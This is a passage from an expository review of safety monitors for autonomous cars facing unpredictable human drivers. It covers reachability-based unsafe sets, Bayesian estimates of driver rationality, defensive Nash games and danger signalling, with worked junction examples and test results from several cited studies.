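The switching controller braked hard and swerved far outside the lane, while the combined controller swerved only as much as it had to. The combined controller's safety scores were almost as good as the switching controller's, and its passengers would have felt forces almost as mild as with tracking alone. The researchers also tested it against a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car, which the robot had to detect with its own laser sensors, and had some success at about 4 metres per second.

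The robot avoided the careless driver, but V dropped below zero in every case, which the theory rules out. In one run it fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, which would mean an overlap of 30 centimetres if the human had then acted in the most dangerous way possible. The stored values were calculated as if the robot could turn its front wheels instantly, but turning them from full lock on one side to the other takes about two seconds. Leung and colleagues therefore do not claim that safety is strictly guaranteed.

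Starting the evasive action earlier, with a safety margin above 0.5, might have given the steering time to catch up, but the robot would then have been unable to swap lanes even with a considerate driver. The monitor was already too cautious in other ways. In simulation, the robot swerved when a human car merely kept to its own lane, slightly off centre, because the model allowed the human to change direction instantly. Without a wall in the model, the robot left the road altogether.

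### Estimating how far to trust the driver

Tian and colleagues keep the zero-sum game but restrict the actions that the human in the game may take. The allowed actions depend on how well a model of ordinary driving fits the real driver's behaviour so far.

The model is a noisily rational driver, as in Fisac and colleagues' planner, but in one of two roles. A *follower* responds to the robot's plan and takes a course of action u_H with a probability proportional to

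exp(β R_H(x, u_H, u_R)),

where R_H is the human's reward and β is again how reliably the driver picks well. At β = 0, the driver picks at random. A *leader* uses the same formula, except that u_R is no longer the robot's plan but the robot's best response to whatever the human does. The leader expects the robot to give way.

Avoiding a collision is one of five weighted terms in R_H, alongside speed, comfort, keeping to a path and making progress. The model therefore gives safety no absolute priority, much like the reward in Sadigh and colleagues' planner.

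The robot does not know the driver's role or β, so it keeps a probability for every combination of two roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20). It updates these with Bayes' rule, multiplying each probability by how likely that kind of driver was to take the action just observed, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

Suppose, in a simplified version, that a driver can only slow or hold speed. Slowing is worth 3 more than holding speed to a follower, and 3 less to a leader. A follower slows with probability 57% if β is 0.1, 95% if it is 1, and almost 100% if it is 20. For a leader, the figures are 43%, 5% and almost zero. The six combinations of role and β start out equally likely.

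If the driver slows twice, the probability that they are a follower rises from 50% to 92%, and the probability that β is only 0.1 falls from 33% to 21%. If the driver then holds speed, the probability that β is 0.1 jumps to 84%. Neither a reliable follower nor a reliable leader would have behaved like this, so the robot infers a low β, which measures how poorly its model explains this driver. The robot needn't work out whether the driver is distracted, confused or hostile.

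The monitor turns these probabilities into a new unsafe set in three steps:

1. It averages over the six kinds of driver to find how probable each possible course of action is.
2. It discards every course with a probability of 0.001 or less.
3. It notes the most extreme acceleration, braking and steering in the courses that remain, and looks up the backward reachable set for a human limited to that range.

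Tian and colleagues calculated a collection of these sets beforehand, because solving the game again at each moment would take too long. The third step deliberately ignores when each action occurs, so if one remaining course begins with hard braking and another ends with acceleration, the monitor guards against a human who does either at any time.

When the probability of β = 0.1 is high, all courses become about equally likely. With 200 candidates, for instance, a driver choosing at random would take each one 0.5% of the time. The monitor would then discard none of them and return to the full worst case, but only if its cut-off is lower than that share.

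### What the tests found

Tian and colleagues ran 20 simulated encounters for each of three kinds of driver, on a roundabout and in a highway lane change. One kind fitted the model, one fitted it with more random error, and one, which they call distracted, kept the controls constant whatever the robot did. The table shows how often the monitor overrode the planner.

| Driver | Road | Override rate, full worst case | Override rate, adaptive monitor |
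|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | Roundabout | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Noisy | Roundabout | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Distracted | Roundabout | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Fits the model | Highway | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Noisy | Highway | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | Highway | 64.8 | 62.3 |

No collisions occurred with either monitor, but with only 20 runs per row, the true collision rate could have been as high as 14%. (The researchers define the override rate as a number of time steps, but they also describe the fall from 23.3 to 4.7 as about 20%, which makes sense only if the figures are percentages.) On the roundabout, the robot's own reward was about 28% higher than under the full worst case when the driver fitted the model. When the driver was distracted, the two rewards were practically the same, as expected if the monitor had detected that the model didn't apply.

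They then removed each half of the model in turn. Without the estimate of β, the monitor could still tell whether the driver was leading or following, but it had no measure of how reliable that answer was. With the distracted driver on the roundabout, it overrode the planner at a rate of only 11.3, and the table gives a collision rate of 25, presumably a percentage, which would mean five crashes in 20 runs. A monitor that kept β but treated the human as acting in isolation had no collisions with the driver who fitted the model. However, it intervened at a rate of 24.7, about as often as the full worst-case monitor, because it misclassified a driver making room as one behaving oddly.

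To see how real drivers compare, Tian and colleagues took 200 recorded interactions between pairs of cars, labelled one car in each pair as the robot, and replayed both cars' actions. The adaptive monitor's unsafe sets were much smaller than the worst-case ones, and it flagged fewer interactions. But it still flagged some of the things people did, as did an idealised monitor given in advance the range of controls the human would use in the next two seconds. The researchers attribute this to the loose third step and to the zero-sum game, which assumes that even a human with a narrow range of actions will use them to cause a crash.

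An earlier workshop version, *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021), gives a clearer idea of how common these false alarms are. It replayed 15 roundabout encounters, all of which had ended safely. The full worst-case set flagged all 15. A set based on a learned forecast of the human's path flagged nine, and one that also inferred whether the driver was leading or following flagged four. Because no encounter was dangerous, the test could reveal false alarms but not missed ones. In both replay tests, the recorded drivers were responding to another person rather than to a robot with a monitor.

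### A driver who stops cooperating

At each moment, the adaptive monitor still guarantees that a robot outside the current unsafe set can avoid a collision, provided the human stays within the current limits for as long as the monitor looks ahead. The guarantee no longer holds when the human exceeds those limits. The monitor then switches to a larger unsafe set, and the robot may already be inside it.

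Better software couldn't remove this flaw, because every move that the relaxed monitor allows and the strict one forbids takes the robot into a state from which a worst-case human could hit it. The time the robot saves also comes from those moves. The monitor therefore needs evidence that a driver has departed from the model while the robot can still escape.

In the crossing example, suppose the human is 50 metres from the junction and starts braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, which is enough to stop 5 metres short of it. The robot watches for one second and then starts to move, and for one more second it can still stop before the human's lane. By the end of that second, the human is 25 metres away and has slowed to 10 metres per second. Their behaviour so far fits a reliable follower, so the robot continues, although it needs 3 more seconds to finish crossing.

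At that moment the human looks down at a phone and lifts their foot off the brake, and the car continues at 10 metres per second. It will reach the junction in 2.5 seconds, half a second before the robot is clear. If the human looks up after one second, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared again is enough. After 1.5 seconds they need to brake at 4.4, and after 2 seconds at 10, which is about the tyres' limit.

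Even a monitor that detected the change instantly could not restore the worst-case guarantee. A human who accelerates at 3 m/s² from 10 m/s covers 43.5 metres in 3 seconds, and this one is 25 metres away. The robot can take its evasive control, but if it is already crossing as fast as it can, the outcome depends on the human. Inference would not have helped earlier either, because an attentive driver and one about to pick up a phone had moved in exactly the same way.

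In practice, the monitor takes time to detect a departure from the model. Tian and colleagues compare the model with the last two seconds of driving, so half a second after the human stops braking, three quarters of that record still shows a cooperative driver. A long run of cooperative behaviour also makes the monitor slower to change its estimate. In the two-action example, one contrary move after two cooperative ones raised the probability of an unreliable driver to 84%. After ten cooperative moves, the first contrary move raises it only to 6%, the second to 36%, and the third to 84%. A designer can prevent this added delay by setting a minimum for that probability, but the monitor will then intervene more often with drivers who are perfectly reliable.

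The simulations did not include a driver like this one. Their distracted driver ignored the robot from the start, so the monitor had the whole approach to detect the distraction.

The monitor also has to predict far enough ahead. Tian and colleagues used two seconds, which is too short for this junction. Even a human who accelerates from 15 metres per second covers only 36 metres in that time. The monitor would therefore predict no collision with a car 50 metres away and would let the robot pull out, however low its confidence that the driver would follow the model.

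### Planning for a short lapse

A robot can assume from the outset that other drivers will lapse for a while, rather than wait for evidence. Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, divide the robot's planning period in two. For the first T_adv seconds, the other road users have a cost function that falls as they approach the robot, so they try to hit it. After that, they have ordinary costs, including a penalty for coming too close. Only the robot has to satisfy the constraint that keeps everyone a minimum distance apart. The researchers look for a local Nash equilibrium of this game.

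The robot expects cooperation throughout if T_adv is zero, and never expects it if T_adv covers the whole period. To see the effect of values in between, suppose the robot pulls out at the junction and the human first accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, then brakes to let it clear.

| Length of hostile phase | Braking the human then needs |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.25 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 2.6 m/s² |
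| 1 s | 4.6 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 7.9 m/s² |

A robot that counts on no more than 3 metres per second squared of braking from drivers could pull out if it allowed for half a second of hostility, but not if it allowed for a full second.

Chiu and colleagues simulated two scenes, planning 15 seconds ahead. In the first, a car approached the robot in the opposite lane. With no hostile phase, the robot stayed close to its lane because its model predicted that the other car would swerve out of the way. With a five-second hostile phase, the robot moved slightly outwards, which made the imagined attacker give up because any collision would have come after the hostile phase ended. In the second scene, a car turned left across the robot's path while a pedestrian crossed. A one-second hostile phase made the robot speed up and swerve to the right. A laptop solved each game in under 0.75 seconds.

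These demonstrations show the resulting plans, but they involve no human participants and do not prove safety. The plan does not account for a driver whose lapse lasts longer than T_adv. The paper suggests choosing the largest T_adv that leaves the robot's normal plan roughly unchanged, so the level of caution depends on preserving that plan. It would be better to base T_adv on how long drivers actually look away.

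The phases are also in the wrong order for the driver with the phone, who cooperates first and lapses later. Chiu and colleagues propose the reverse order as future work, with the example of a robot that approaches an intersection gradually because someone might run a red light. Frequent replanning would have some of the same effect. If the robot repeated the calculation just before it could no longer stop, with the human 25 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second, one hostile second would leave the human needing to brake at 6.25 metres per second squared. A robot with a limit of 3 would then stay out of the lane.

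### Finding out whether the person has noticed

A driver who fails to brake may not have seen the robot, in which case a horn could help. Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick, in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, build this into the model of the human with a single number, the danger awareness coefficient c. The human picks the action that minimises

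η₁ × (cost of not reaching the goal) + c × η₂ × (cost of being near the robot),

where η₁ and η₂ are fixed weights. If c is 1, the person is *concerned*: they know about the robot and help to avoid it. If c is 0, they are *unconcerned* and walk or drive as if the robot weren't there. They may not have seen it, or they may have seen it and decided that keeping clear is the robot's job. The coefficient thus merges anticipation and preference, two of the three parts of the accident-avoidance assumption.

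The robot estimates c with Bayes' rule, using a model in which people act partly on these costs and partly at random. It then predicts where the person could be and chooses the best plan that keeps the probability of coming too close below a threshold. Whenever that limit starts to affect its plan, it turns on a danger signal. The signal may alert someone who was unaware, and the robot learns from the person's response whether or not it does. A person who carries on is probably unconcerned, so the robot stops for them.

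The tests simulated a car on a narrow street and a pedestrian crossing it. Of 1,000 pedestrians, half were concerned, a quarter were unconcerned and a quarter became concerned once they noticed the signal. Signalling cut the number of times the car slowed down by about 90% and the number of full stops by about 70%. With this method, the car also made about 50% fewer slowdowns and 70% fewer full stops than with an earlier planner that estimates how well its model fits the pedestrian but has no term for awareness.

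The size of the benefit from signalling depends on the mix of pedestrians, which the researchers chose, and they defined a quarter of them as responding to the signal. The signal does little for someone who has noticed the car and is counting on it to stop. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues show that their model treats such people as unconcerned, because someone who expects the other party to be careful has no need to be careful and will act exactly like someone who has seen nothing. Soni and Fox's volunteers, who stepped out to test the passenger's reactions, would fit that description. The robot may also mistake a careful pedestrian for an unconcerned one, and stop unnecessarily, if the pedestrian misjudges where the car is and reacts late.

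The method limits risk but doesn't exclude it. In the simulations, it allowed up to a 10% chance, at each future moment, that the car would be within a set distance of the pedestrian. Coming that close is less serious than a crash, but 10% is still far above the 0.5% that would make going worthwhile in the game of Chicken. The robot can also run out of acceptable actions, because having a plan that meets the limit now doesn't guarantee that there will be one a moment later.

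Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, extended the model to movement in two dimensions and to people who plan several steps ahead. In their simulations, a robot that accounted for this foresight made tighter predictions, and both it and the human followed smoother, shorter paths. They also tested the method on a real ground robot as a person walked towards it. The robot distinguished concerned from unconcerned behaviour, and its path deviated 62% more when the person was unconcerned.

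That robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second in each direction and updated its plan twice a second. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres between updates at that rate. The threshold was 5%, and the guarantee is again probabilistic. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh consider computation the main obstacle to wider use, and the amount required grows as the robot looks further ahead.

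### Allowing for surprises before they happen

Tian and colleagues' monitor decides which human actions to guard against using only what it has learned so far. A *belief-space* safety filter also accounts for what it might learn next. It treats the robot's probabilities about the human as part of the state, along with the positions and speeds of the cars. For each move the robot might make, the filter checks how the human could respond, how the probabilities would change as a result, and whether the robot could still escape at that point.

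In the crossing example, this matters most in the last second in which the robot can stop. If a belief-space filter still includes a lapse among the human's possible actions, it keeps the robot out of the lane, because the robot would see the lapse too late to react. It does this even though the human has so far done everything right. If the robot were a little farther back, with time to see the lapse and stop, the same filter would let it roll forward.

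The filter in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* works this way. Its guarantee doesn't cover behaviour that the robot has almost ruled out, so a robot facing the driver with the phone must always allow for some chance of a lapse, even if the car has been slowing steadily. But a robot that guards fully against a lapse in every driver waits at the junction for all of them. To go, it has to treat some lapses as too unlikely or too brief to count, and its designers need data on real drivers to decide which ones.
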